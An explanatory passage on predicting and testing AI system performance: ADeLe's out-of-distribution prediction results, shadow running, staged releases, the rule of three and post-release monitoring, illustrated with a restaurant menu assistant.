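| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

The last column shows how far the predicted success rates were from the real ones, in percentage points. Using a model's average score as the prediction would give an AUROC of 0.5, because every question would get the same chance of success. On familiar tasks, a fine-tuned language model given the full questions predicted success about as well as ADeLe, but it did much worse on new benchmarks.

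ADeLe therefore carries over better than the alternatives, but its predictions still get worse on benchmarks unlike its own. An AUROC of 0.75 means it ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. The drop was largest for reasoning models, at 0.05 to 0.11. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the training questions, including a shortage of very hard ones, and expect better coverage to remove it, but they haven't yet shown this. The left-out benchmarks were also collections of written questions, so the results don't show how well the method would predict failures on photographs of QR codes.

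Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be a misreading of the preprint, which reports an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. AUROC is a different measure from accuracy. An accuracy figure would also need a baseline, since GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and always predicting success would therefore be 71% accurate.

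### Sampling real inputs at limited cost

A developer can test a system on real inputs instead of guessing which ones it will receive, provided that failures during testing do little harm.

In shadow running, a new system processes real inputs alongside the existing one, but nobody acts on the new system's output. The developer of the restaurant assistant could run a new version on every photograph that diners send, show them only the old version's answers, and have staff check the cases where the two disagree. This takes computing power and some staff time, and the developer needs permission to use the photographs. Checking only disagreements misses any mistake that both versions share, so staff should also check a random sample of cases where the versions agree.

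Shadow running also makes rare inputs easier to study. If a simple detector flags pictures that contain a QR code, staff can check 300 flagged pictures and 300 others. If they find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1% for each group, after 600 checks instead of hundreds of thousands. The limit for flagged pictures wouldn't cover QR codes that the detector missed.

Some effects don't appear until people act on the output, as when other drivers react to what a robotaxi does. A staged release like the kind CrowdStrike adopted starts with a small group, so the test includes these reactions.

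The rule of three helps to choose the size of each stage. After n clean requests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many requests, the developer should be prepared for up to

10n × 3/n = 30

failures, whatever the value of n. If the next stage is only twice as large, the figure is six. Ten tolerable mistakes in a menu app may be acceptable, but where one failure could kill somebody, even small steps carry a real risk and the developer needs other evidence before the first of them.

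The first group must resemble the later ones. If a company starts with its own staff, it will learn little about customers with old phones or menus in other languages. Some inputs also depend on the date. A two-week stage in July won't include snow and probably won't include a city-wide power cut. Jones and colleagues likewise note that beta tests can reduce the mismatch between testing and use but can't account for changes over time.

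Developers therefore have to keep monitoring after the full release. Software can report crashes automatically, but finding silent failures requires checking the outputs. If staff check 100 random answers a day, they will find a fault that affects 0.1% of answers after about ten days on average, and one that affects 0.001% after nearly three years. Automatic checks can cover far more answers. For example, a program can decode every QR code and compare the address in it with the one the assistant gives.

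Jones and colleagues suggest also monitoring near misses, by tracking the highest probability of a dangerous answer among recent requests. If that probability starts to rise, the developer may be able to act before a dangerous answer reaches a user. Whichever alarm the developer uses, they also need a quick way to return to the previous version, and should test that process before the release.
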